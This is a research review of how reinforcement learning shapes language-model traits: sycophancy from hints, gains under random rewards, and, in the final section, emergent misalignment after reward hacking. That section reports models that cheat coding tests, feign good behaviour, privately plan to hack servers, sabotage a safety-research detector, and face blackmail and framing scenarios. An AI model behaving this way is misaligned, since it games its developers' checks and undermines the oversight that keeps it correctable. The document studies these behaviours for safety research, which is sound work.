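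They did simulate hitchhiking in the narrow sense. In a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, they gave every answer a quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when negative.

### Hints that are sometimes right

Soubki and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. In five conditions, each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B", which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no hints. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, whether or not the answer matched the hint. They ran each condition with three seeds, for 100 updates per run.

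The researchers measured sycophancy on 512 questions, presenting each with two different wrong hints, one at a time. If the model chose D more often when the hint was D than when the hint was another wrong option, the hint had influenced its answer. A score of 0 means the hints had no influence, and 1 means the model always copied them.

In the three conditions with the most accurate hints, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint. The hints' influence stayed near zero in the conditions with 10% accuracy, 25% accuracy or no hints.

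A simple calculation accounts for the pattern. Suppose the untrained model picks one of the four options at random. When the hint is right, an answer that follows it earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the covariance between following and reward is 0.25 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.1875. When the hint is wrong, an answer that follows it earns 0 and the others average one third, which gives 0.25 × 0.75 × (−1/3) = −0.0625. The average depends on the mixture:

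| Correct hints in training | Average covariance of following with reward | Influence of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.0375 | Near zero |
| 25% | 0 | Near zero |
| 50% | 0.0625 | Almost total |
| 75% | 0.125 | Almost total |
| 90% | 0.1625 | Almost total |

Copying hints increases reward once the hints are right more often than the model would be by itself. The model could write at most 16 tokens and had to answer with a letter, so it had no room to work through the calculation, and the hint was an easy source of reward. Training therefore selected, in the strict sense, for following hints. It never rewarded agreement with wrong hints, but that agreement spread because the model followed right and wrong hints alike.

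The experiment therefore clearly shows sycophantic behaviour arising without any rater who enjoys agreement. It is less clear that the behaviour resembles flattery, because some prompts attributed the suggestion to "another person", and a model that can't do the sum can reasonably rely on a source that is right 90% of the time. The result still shows one way a correctness reward could raise a score like OLMo 3's, if users' beliefs in the training prompts tended to be true.

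### Two different covariances

Soubki and colleagues' estimates from the Price equation differed from the measured change in sycophancy by less than 0.033 at the end of training, averaged over seeds. Because the equation must hold for any change, this close agreement is not evidence about the cause.

Suppose the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 30%. On average, training has multiplied the probability of agreeing answers by 1.5 and that of the rest by 0.875. The covariance of agreement with $\omega$ is then 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.5 − 0.875) = 0.10, which equals the rise. It would be 0.10 whether the rise happened because raters preferred agreement, because momentum pushed the parameters that way, or because the rewards were random. In an experiment, any difference between the covariance and the rise comes from estimating the terms with a limited sample.

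Frank makes the same point about fitness in the Price equation. Fitness measures how frequencies changed, and it matches performance only if performance accounts for every force acting on those frequencies. Soubki and colleagues also say that their method is accounting, not forecasting. Calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model, so it can't be done before the update.

Explaining a trait's change by its covariance with *reward* is a causal claim. A researcher can calculate that covariance from the old model and the reward model alone, then find after training that the claim was wrong. Shapira and colleagues' theorem is also an identity, but only for an ideal solution in which the answers to each prompt can change independently, so applying it to real training is a prediction.

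The hint experiment shows how that prediction can fail. On prompts with wrong hints, following the hint has a negative covariance with reward, so analyzing these prompts separately predicts that sycophancy will fall. But in the conditions with accurate hints, sycophancy rose almost to its maximum. Rewarding the model for following correct hints had changed parameters that it also used when hints were wrong, an effect called transfer. Averaging the covariance over all the training prompts gives the right direction, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will always work.

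If a trait's covariance with reward is positive and the trait spreads as predicted, the reward is a plausible cause, although a trait that hitchhikes on another, rewarded trait would look the same. If the trait spreads while its covariance with reward is zero, researchers should look for transfer or an artefact of the optimiser. The Price equation alone cannot distinguish these cases.

### Traits inside the model

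Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits that aren't visible in a model's answers. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. From 32,768 features in the middle of a two-billion-parameter model, they chose 15 before training: the five that correlated most positively with correct answers to arithmetic word problems, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation.

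They then trained the model for 20 steps with a reward for correct answers, changing only the layers above the one they were measuring, so a given answer always produced the same feature values and the transmission term was zero. The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. These changes levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy kept improving. The uncorrelated features changed temporarily in some cases but stayed near their starting levels overall.

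The initial correlation with reward predicted the direction of change, a result that, unlike the match with the Price equation, could have come out differently. The correlation did not reliably predict the size of the change. Part of it may also come from differences between the questions, since easy problems could activate different features from hard ones. The researchers did not identify what the features represent, so the experiment provides no specific evidence about sycophancy.

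When they allowed all layers to change, transmission became substantial for some features. One feature had a selection term of about +0.10 over the first three steps and a transmission term of about −0.15. Answers that activated the feature became more common, but the same text now activated it less, so its average level fell. Someone who saw only the fall would conclude that training had worked against the feature. The original estimates were based on the equivalent of only 6 to 12 independent answers, but fresh samples confirmed the signs of both terms in all three runs.

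Soubki and colleagues suggest monitoring internal traits throughout training, in case an unwanted trait doesn't show in the model's outputs. They concede that freezing the lower layers may be impractical in real training, and if those layers aren't frozen, the feature's meaning may change.

### Whether the kinds share an internal cause

Yang and colleagues looked for sycophancy inside their three models. They recorded each model's activations for two answers to each of 450 opinion questions, one that agreed with the user and one that did not. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction in the model's internal space. They could make the model more or less sycophantic by moving its activations one way or the other along that direction.

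They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated this direction. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning datasets. In two of the models, preference data activated the direction about as strongly on average as fine-tuning data, but there was far less preference data. Yang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive rather than causal. Text can activate a direction without training the model to move along it, and a stronger test would be to remove the high-scoring datasets and retrain the model.

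Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the directions that represent character traits in a model largely form by early *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. If sycophancy develops the same way, later rewards would mostly strengthen or weaken an existing representation.

Yang and colleagues derived their direction entirely from opinion questions, so none of this shows that all kinds of sycophancy depend on the same direction. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that different kinds have separate causes, and the behavioural results give some support to this view. In all three of Yang and colleagues' models, fine-tuning increased opinion and social sycophancy but made the models less likely to abandon a correct answer. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, two kinds of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning while a third showed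 no trend. A single internal cause could still produce this pattern if fine-tuning also made models better at the mathematical and medical questions in the objection test, and so harder to talk out of a right answer.

Researchers could test this by suppressing the opinion direction and running the other tests on the model. If the model also stopped giving in to objections and validating doubtful premises, but could still agree with users who are right, the kinds of sycophancy would share at least part of their mechanism.

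## Reasoning habits that grow even when rewards are random

A trait that covaries positively with reward may spread because of that reward, but it might have spread anyway. To find out, researchers can retrain the same model with rewards assigned by coin toss. These rewards don't depend on an answer's content, so they favour no trait. If a trait still grows across repeated runs, something other than what the reward favours is making it grow.

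In 2025, several groups used random rewards as a control when training models to solve mathematics problems. One widely used model's test scores rose almost as much with random rewards as with rewards for correct answers, and the model also wrote code more often. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

### How GRPO updates a model

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The usual algorithm is GRPO, the method that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used in their sycophancy experiment. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, often 16. GRPO then gives each answer an *advantage*, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

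$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the group has no effect.

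The algorithm usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. After the first update, the model no longer matches the version that wrote the answers, and further updates could push it too far on the strength of old samples. GRPO therefore *clips* the updates. For each token it calculates $\rho$, the current probability divided by the probability when the model wrote the answer, and maximises

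$$\min\left(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a rewarded answer no longer raises a token's probability once that probability has risen by 20%, and a penalised answer no longer lowers it once it has fallen by 20%.

When rewards are random, every answer's expected advantage is zero. Reward can still correlate with a trait by chance within a particular group of answers, for instance if the three answers that mention a diagram all happen to be rewarded. A trait can therefore drift up or down in a single run, as gene variants drift in a small population, but chance should not push it in the same direction every time.

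### Gains from coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, and it scored 49.4% before this training. Each training run lasted 300 steps. The runs all used the same questions, except the one with incorrect rewards, which used only questions that the model usually got wrong.

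| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The untrained model's most common answer, where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box that the instructions asked for | 13.8 |

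Only the random reward is a clean control. Shao and colleagues point out that many incorrect answers are close to the right one, so rewarding them also rewards reasoning that is mostly sound. The incorrect reward also requires the model to give its answer in a form the program can read.

With random rewards, the model gained 15–20 points whether each answer had a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of reward, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one answer in each batch of 1,024 earned a reward. When no answer could earn a reward, the model did not change.

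Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with all the non-random rewards. Models from Meta's Llama family and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family nearly always stayed about the same or got worse with random or incorrect rewards.

### Code that never runs

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it can't run the code. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, correctly predicted the output (10.816653826391969), and then gave the exact answer, 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this *code reasoning*. Before training, 65% of the model's answers to MATH-500 used code reasoning, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28% of answers in words alone.

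Under most of the rewards, the share of answers that used code reasoning rose to about 90% within 15 steps. It rose more slowly with random rewards but eventually reached 95.6%. With rewards based on the true answers, it rose sharply and then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words.

By a rough calculation, if answers with code stayed 60.9% correct and the others 28%, raising the share of code from 65% to 95.6% would lift overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That increase is roughly half of the gain from random rewards. The rest would have to come from other changes, and Shao and colleagues mention that the trained model also repeats itself less.

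The researchers also changed the habit directly by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. They then tried rewarding an answer only if it met the reward's original condition and contained no Python. The format reward stopped improving the model, as expected if it had worked by encouraging code. But the reward for incorrect answers helped as much as before on MATH-500, though less on harder tests, so code reasoning was not the only way training could raise scores.

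Code reasoning can also become rarer, even in a Qwen model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers, but it was right 61.5% of the time without code and 39.9% with it. Training with true, majority-vote or incorrect rewards reduced its use of code, while training with format or random rewards did not. Selection would produce this pattern, because rewards with some connection to correctness would discourage a habit that made answers less accurate. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found the same contrast on logic puzzles, where true rewards made code rarer but format and random rewards had no significant effect. It also found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although that model almost never writes code.

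### How clipping could favour a common habit

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping supplies the push that a random reward lacks. Their argument follows a single token through the updates from one batch:

1. While the token's probability stays within 20% of its starting value, rewarded and penalised answers push it up and down equally, so the average push is zero.
2. If its probability drifts more than 20% above the starting value, clipping switches off the upward push from rewarded answers. Penalised answers still push it down, so the average push is downward.
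3. If its probability drifts more than 20% below the starting value, clipping switches off the downward push, and the average push is upward.
4. A probability cannot exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to trigger the downward push, so clipping can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.02 triggers the downward push at 0.024.

Any token that starts with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, has this protection. Since probabilities must add up to one, common tokens gain at the expense of rare ones, and a model that usually writes Python ends up writing it almost always. If so, the growth of code reasoning is an artefact of the optimiser. In Price equation terms, the habit covaries with the change in an answer's probability but not with its reward.

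Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. In one, they deleted it from the loss. In the other two, they changed the batch sizes so that the algorithm made only one update per batch, which leaves no drift to clip. Over 650 steps, the model with clipping gained about 21 points and wrote more code, while the models without it showed no reliable improvement.

That comparison has weaknesses. The runs with altered batch sizes made an eighth as many updates, so they had less chance to change in any direction. The runs with clipping deleted varied widely with the random seed, and some reached high accuracy by chance. Shao and colleagues called the mechanism a conjecture in the paper's first version and left it to future work, but in the abstract of the 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

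### The case against clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite with the same model and similar settings. In repeated runs with random rewards, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with clipping. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. Chen and colleagues calculate from this that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no useful learning signal.

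The comparison of sizes is weaker evidence than the repeated runs, in which the model improved where the clipping account predicts no consistent gain. Under random rewards, the larger part of the update points in a different direction each time, while a bias always points the same way. After $n$ independent updates, noise of size 17 typically adds up to $17\sqrt{n}$, and a bias of size 1 adds up to $n$. The two are equal after 289 updates, so a small bias could matter in a run of several hundred steps.

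Chen and colleagues confirm part of that account. The model's answers became less varied during training with clipping and more varied without it. But accuracy rose in some runs of both kinds, so the drop in variety alone cannot explain the higher scores.

They propose that random rewards help strong models because strong models lose less from bad marking. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are correct, a coin toss deprives the correct answers of an expected

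$$\frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

in credit. With 8 of 16 correct, the loss is 4, and with 14 correct it is only 1.75. In line with this, a strong Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers improved with random rewards, but a small Qwen2.5-Math model did not show similar gains.

However, this loss equals all the credit that accurate marking would have given the correct answers, so on average random rewards give correct answers no advantage in either strong or weak models. The formula can explain why random rewards disrupt a strong model less, but not why the model improves.

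Other researchers doubt there is a consistent gain to explain. Oertell and colleagues (2025), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. They attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

A more precise test of clipping would change only its upper limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes variants of the algorithm that set the two limits separately and raise the upper one so that the model explores more. Without any upper limit, clipping could only raise the probabilities of tokens, whether they were common or rare. If Shao and colleagues are right, code reasoning should then lose much of its advantage under random rewards. The test would need many seeds at each setting.

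### Whether the model had seen the test

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included MATH-500, in which case random rewards might only help the model recall memorized answers. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue. They used LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, for comparison.

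| Model and test | Rest of question reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining text contained much of MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, suggest that such leaks matter. On the 2024 questions, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 questions, which postdate the models' training data, true rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each year's set has only 30 questions, though, so these differences are uncertain.

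Wu and colleagues next generated arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and tested it on 300 others. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

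Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked test questions caused the gains on MATH-500. But their new test also differs from MATH-500 in other ways. It consists of bare calculations, and because the answers are long decimals, the accurate reward gave partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps with word problems might not help with arithmetic. Testing on new problems in the style of MATH-500 would isolate the effect of the leak.

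Leaked questions and clipping could also work together. Wu and colleagues also use the clipping argument, reasoning that if the model has memorised an answer, its tokens start with high probabilities, which clipping can only push up. In the 10-step calculations, a typical token starts near 0.5, so clipping limits both increases and decreases in its probability.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for stored answers inside the model. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. During training with incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the full text, including the question, became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo, the answers and the full text both became less predictable.

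They then copied activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the higher accuracy. Copying MLP activations worked better than copying those of attention heads. The effect remained strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They found nothing similar in Llama. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18–20 trigger retrieval of memorised answers. They also report that they could raise or lower performance on leaked tests by scaling particular neurons' activity.

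These experiments locate a change that affects accuracy, but they show less clearly whether that change is memorisation. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model could meet that condition by using more code or by following the instructions better. Yan and colleagues also studied another test, Minerva Math, because its scores changed dramatically. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each Minerva Math question, it could complete only 0.37% of them. Large gains can therefore occur without clear signs that the model memorised the questions.

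### A starting score that was too low

Some of the improvement may come from how researchers measured the untrained model. Developers usually put a question inside a *template*, a fixed set of instructions and markers, before giving it to a model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its usual template, 69.0% with no template and 0% with a template from another company. Shao and colleagues' model reached 70.8% after training with random rewards. Training may therefore have done little more than help the model work with a template that had lowered its score. Wu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own measurements.

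Other changes to the prompt have similar effects. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that irrelevant placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a single worked example in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%. That paper also checked whether training only taught its models to put answers in the required box. A second language model judged the answers regardless of the box and gave nearly the same scores, so presentation alone did not explain the gains from training. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the improvement on subjects outside the training data comes from answer format.

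Even accurate rewards may mostly make a model use abilities it already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models beat the original models when each was allowed one attempt, but the original models caught up and eventually overtook them when allowed many. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic result is evidence against this view, although its comparison stopped at 16 attempts.

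### Longer answers and "aha moments"

Similar questions arise about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek reported that the model's answers became longer and more accurate during training. The company also described an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider earlier steps, often with phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively". Many readers took these changes as signs that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reflect.

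Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero. The base model already produced "Aha", "wait" and offers to verify its work. R1-Zero did so more often, so reinforcement learning may have amplified the habit, but it did not create it. R1-Zero's answers with self-correction were not consistently more accurate than those without it. But this is weak evidence about whether training selected for the habit, because a model may stop to reconsider mainly when a problem is hard. To test whether reconsidering helps, a researcher could delete it from an answer, let the model continue, and see whether it succeeds less often.

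Counting words such as "wait" can also mislead, because a model can write "wait" without changing anything. Liu and colleagues therefore checked keyword counts against a language model's judgement. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses a language model to label specific behaviours, including going back to revise a method and checking an intermediate result.

Liu and colleagues trace part of the growth in length to the way GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token receives a push of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. The algorithm therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, while favouring short answers among the correct ones.

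Liu and colleagues' modified algorithm, Dr. GRPO, removes this division. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers did not keep getting longer, and performance stayed about the same. This training intervention shows that at least some of the growth in length was an optimiser artefact. It does not show how much of R1-Zero's growth had that cause, because they did not retrain R1-Zero, and longer reasoning may also have earned reward by solving more problems.

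### What a random-reward control can rule out

If a trait grows under random rewards, its growth under true rewards is not enough to establish selection. Code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an example. True rewards probably did favour it at first, because the 65% of answers that used code were more accurate than the rest by 0.329. Its covariance with reward was therefore 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.329, or about 0.075. But some of the rise would have happened anyway, so the evidence for selection is that code spread much faster with true rewards than with random ones.

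*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that the most successful ways of solving a problem became more common as a Qwen2.5 model trained with verifiable rewards. Selection would produce this change, but the same comparison with a random-reward run would show how much of it depended on what was rewarded.

Training with a random reward leaves the training questions, the algorithm, the template and the leaked test in place, so it does not show which of them raised the scores. This is why researchers can agree that scores rose and still disagree about the cause.

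Training with random rewards can also fail to reveal a bias caused by the optimiser. GRPO divides by answer length, which weakens both rewards and penalties for long answers. When rewards are random, these two effects cancel on average. With true rewards, wrong answers receive only penalties, and the long ones are penalised less, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. A researcher who saw no growth in length under random rewards could therefore wrongly conclude that the true reward had selected for length. Changing the algorithm, as Liu and colleagues did, is a better test for this kind of bias.

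Results from a single model family can mislead. A researcher who tested only Qwen2.5-Math would think that almost any reward improves reasoning, while one who tested only Llama might conclude that random rewards never help. Testing several Qwen models does not solve the problem, since they may share pretraining data and therefore the same habits and leaked questions. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test different model families and include spurious rewards as a standard control.

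The OLMo models are especially useful here because researchers can search their public training text for examples of a habit or for a test question. OLMo 3 sided with users more often after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers, and the cause is still unknown. Repeating that stage with random rewards would show whether the increase depended on rewarding correct answers.

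## Broad misbehaviour after a model learns to cheat on coding tasks

In the arithmetic experiment with hints, a model rewarded for following correct hints also began to follow wrong ones. Those two behaviours are almost the same, so training one could easily produce the other. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a case where the behaviours were much less alike. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tests also lied about its goals and sabotaged safety research, although the tests rewarded neither. The researchers could largely prevent the lying and sabotage by changing the training prompt, without changing the reward.

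### Rewards that a model can cheat

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing what the developers intended. Programming tasks usually come with automatic tests, and a model can sometimes make the tests report success without solving the problem. Training then selects for cheating, even though the developers don't want it.

Such flaws are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during a single reinforcement learning run. Some of these fixes addressed leaked answers or broken tasks rather than cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. Its developers sent a "hack agent" into their environments and kept closing loopholes until the agent found no more.

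### Anthropic's experiment

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in programming environments from the company's production training. The model first had to know that cheating was possible. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the two methods Anthropic used. The researchers either explained the available cheats in the training prompt or first trained the model on *synthetic documents* (invented articles, papers and blog posts) that described them.

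The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that after the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and feign good behaviour. In one sample, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then wrote the user a harmless answer. When the researchers asked for help with code for the safety study itself, the model wrote a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human preferences only partly helped, because the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks.

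Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces harmful behaviour in unrelated settings. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tracked when it appeared. They used 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong expected answers, so a model had to cheat to pass, and the prompt described the cheats. Their misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from simulated conversations, and two come from scenarios in which the model can frame a colleague for a legal violation or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system.

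Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, and it did not rise in the runs that never learned to. By the end, the models that did learn were cheating almost 100% of the time. This left GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from, so it stopped updating the model. In the runs where Jose and Stastny had also planted documents, misalignment stayed flat once these updates stopped.

### The same reward with a different prompt

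MacDiarmid and colleagues then added text to the training prompt presenting cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. They kept the tests and rewards the same, and removed the added text before testing the model for wider misbehaviour.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a range of such prompts:

| Type of prompt | What it tells the model |
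|---|---|
| Request | Please cheat, because it helps us find flaws in our environments |
| Permission | Your only goal is to make the grading script pass |
| Neutral | Models have been seen to do these things (no judgement attached) |
| Prohibition | Cheating is undesirable, so solve the problems normally |
| Condemnation | Only a dangerously misaligned AI would do this |

The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's experiment, models encouraged to cheat showed the least misbehaviour beyond cheating, and models warned against it showed the most. Jose and Stastny found that prompts permitting cheating reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic says it now uses such prompts when training Claude, in case some cheating goes undetected.

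This result is hard to explain as direct selection for the wider misbehaviour, because a successful cheat earned the same reward under every prompt. The programming tasks also contained no colleague to frame or monitoring system to disable, and by the covariance rule, reward cannot select for an act that never occurs in the training answers. These acts must have come from transfer, and the amount of transfer depended on the prompt's instructions about cheating. A model disobeys its developers if it cheats after a warning, but not if it cheats after a request.

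An earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reported a similar result. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. They also trained a version on the same code, but with requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. This version did not show broad misbehaviour on their standard questions. The training answers were the same in both cases, so they could not alone explain the difference.

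### Two accounts of why permission works

One explanation is that the model generalises from cheating to its own character. An untrustworthy assistant would cheat against instructions, so training the model to do this makes it more like an untrustworthy assistant in general. If the instructions permit cheating, the same behaviour doesn't suggest that the assistant is untrustworthy.

The other explanation does not depend on the model having a character. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that because the instruction already made Spanish likely, training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In their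 experiments on insecure code, a placebo prompt with similar wording but no mention of the unwanted trait did not work. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found that prompts that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to work better as inoculations.

Permission to cheat makes cheating more likely from the start, so the second account can explain why the model learns less of a general tendency to cheat. It can also explain why the model sabotages and lies less, but only if cheating is linked to those behaviours inside the model.

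Jose and Stastny tested whether such links matter by creating a new one. They wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results. They trained Llama on these documents and then trained it to cheat. Afterwards it gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical judgements much more often than the original model. Neither the documents alone nor the cheating alone had a comparable effect. The programming tests did not score ethical judgements, so this is strong evidence that rewarding one behaviour can increase another because the model associates the two.

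Jose and Stastny had less success in breaking the existing link between cheating and bad character. They trained Llama on roughly 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five without. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link instead.

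This complicates the first account, since a model's stated opinion of cheating evidently doesn't determine what it learns from cheating. It may matter more whether the model is following its instructions when it cheats. A model that believes cheating is generally useful still disobeys if it cheats when told not to. Researchers could separate these possibilities with two prompts, one that asks the model to cheat but calls cheating wrong, and another that asks it not to cheat but calls cheating harmless.

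### Persona features

If cheating is linked to wider misbehaviour, the link should be visible inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, which made it broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Soubki and colleagues tracked internal traits, to compare the model before and after:

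1. They measured how much each of 2.1 million features changed on a set of questions that tend to reveal misbehaviour, and kept 1,000 candidates that had become more active.
2. They artificially increased each candidate in the original GPT-4o to see whether it began to misbehave.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect, and checked that reducing them in the misaligned models made those models behave better.

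The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds most in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. In their fine-tuning experiments, its activity perfectly separated aligned models from misaligned ones. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including nasty ones. When the training examples consist of bad advice, strengthening a nasty character lowers the loss because it makes bad advice more probable. The character's other habits get stronger too. On this explanation, training selected for the character, and the unrelated misbehaviour was a side effect.

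Researchers saw the same effect when they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or another disreputable character. A model fine-tuned on another model's bad answers might pick up malice from their wording, but o3-mini wrote its own answers and received only a score, which makes that explanation less likely here.

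Other researchers have since looked for the persona's origin. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

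A direction extracted from a model that is already misaligned might only describe the result of training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting the persona before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing it with random directions. This evidence makes it likely that the model inherited the persona from pretraining. To confirm that villain stories in the pretraining text produced it, researchers would have to remove those stories and train the model again.

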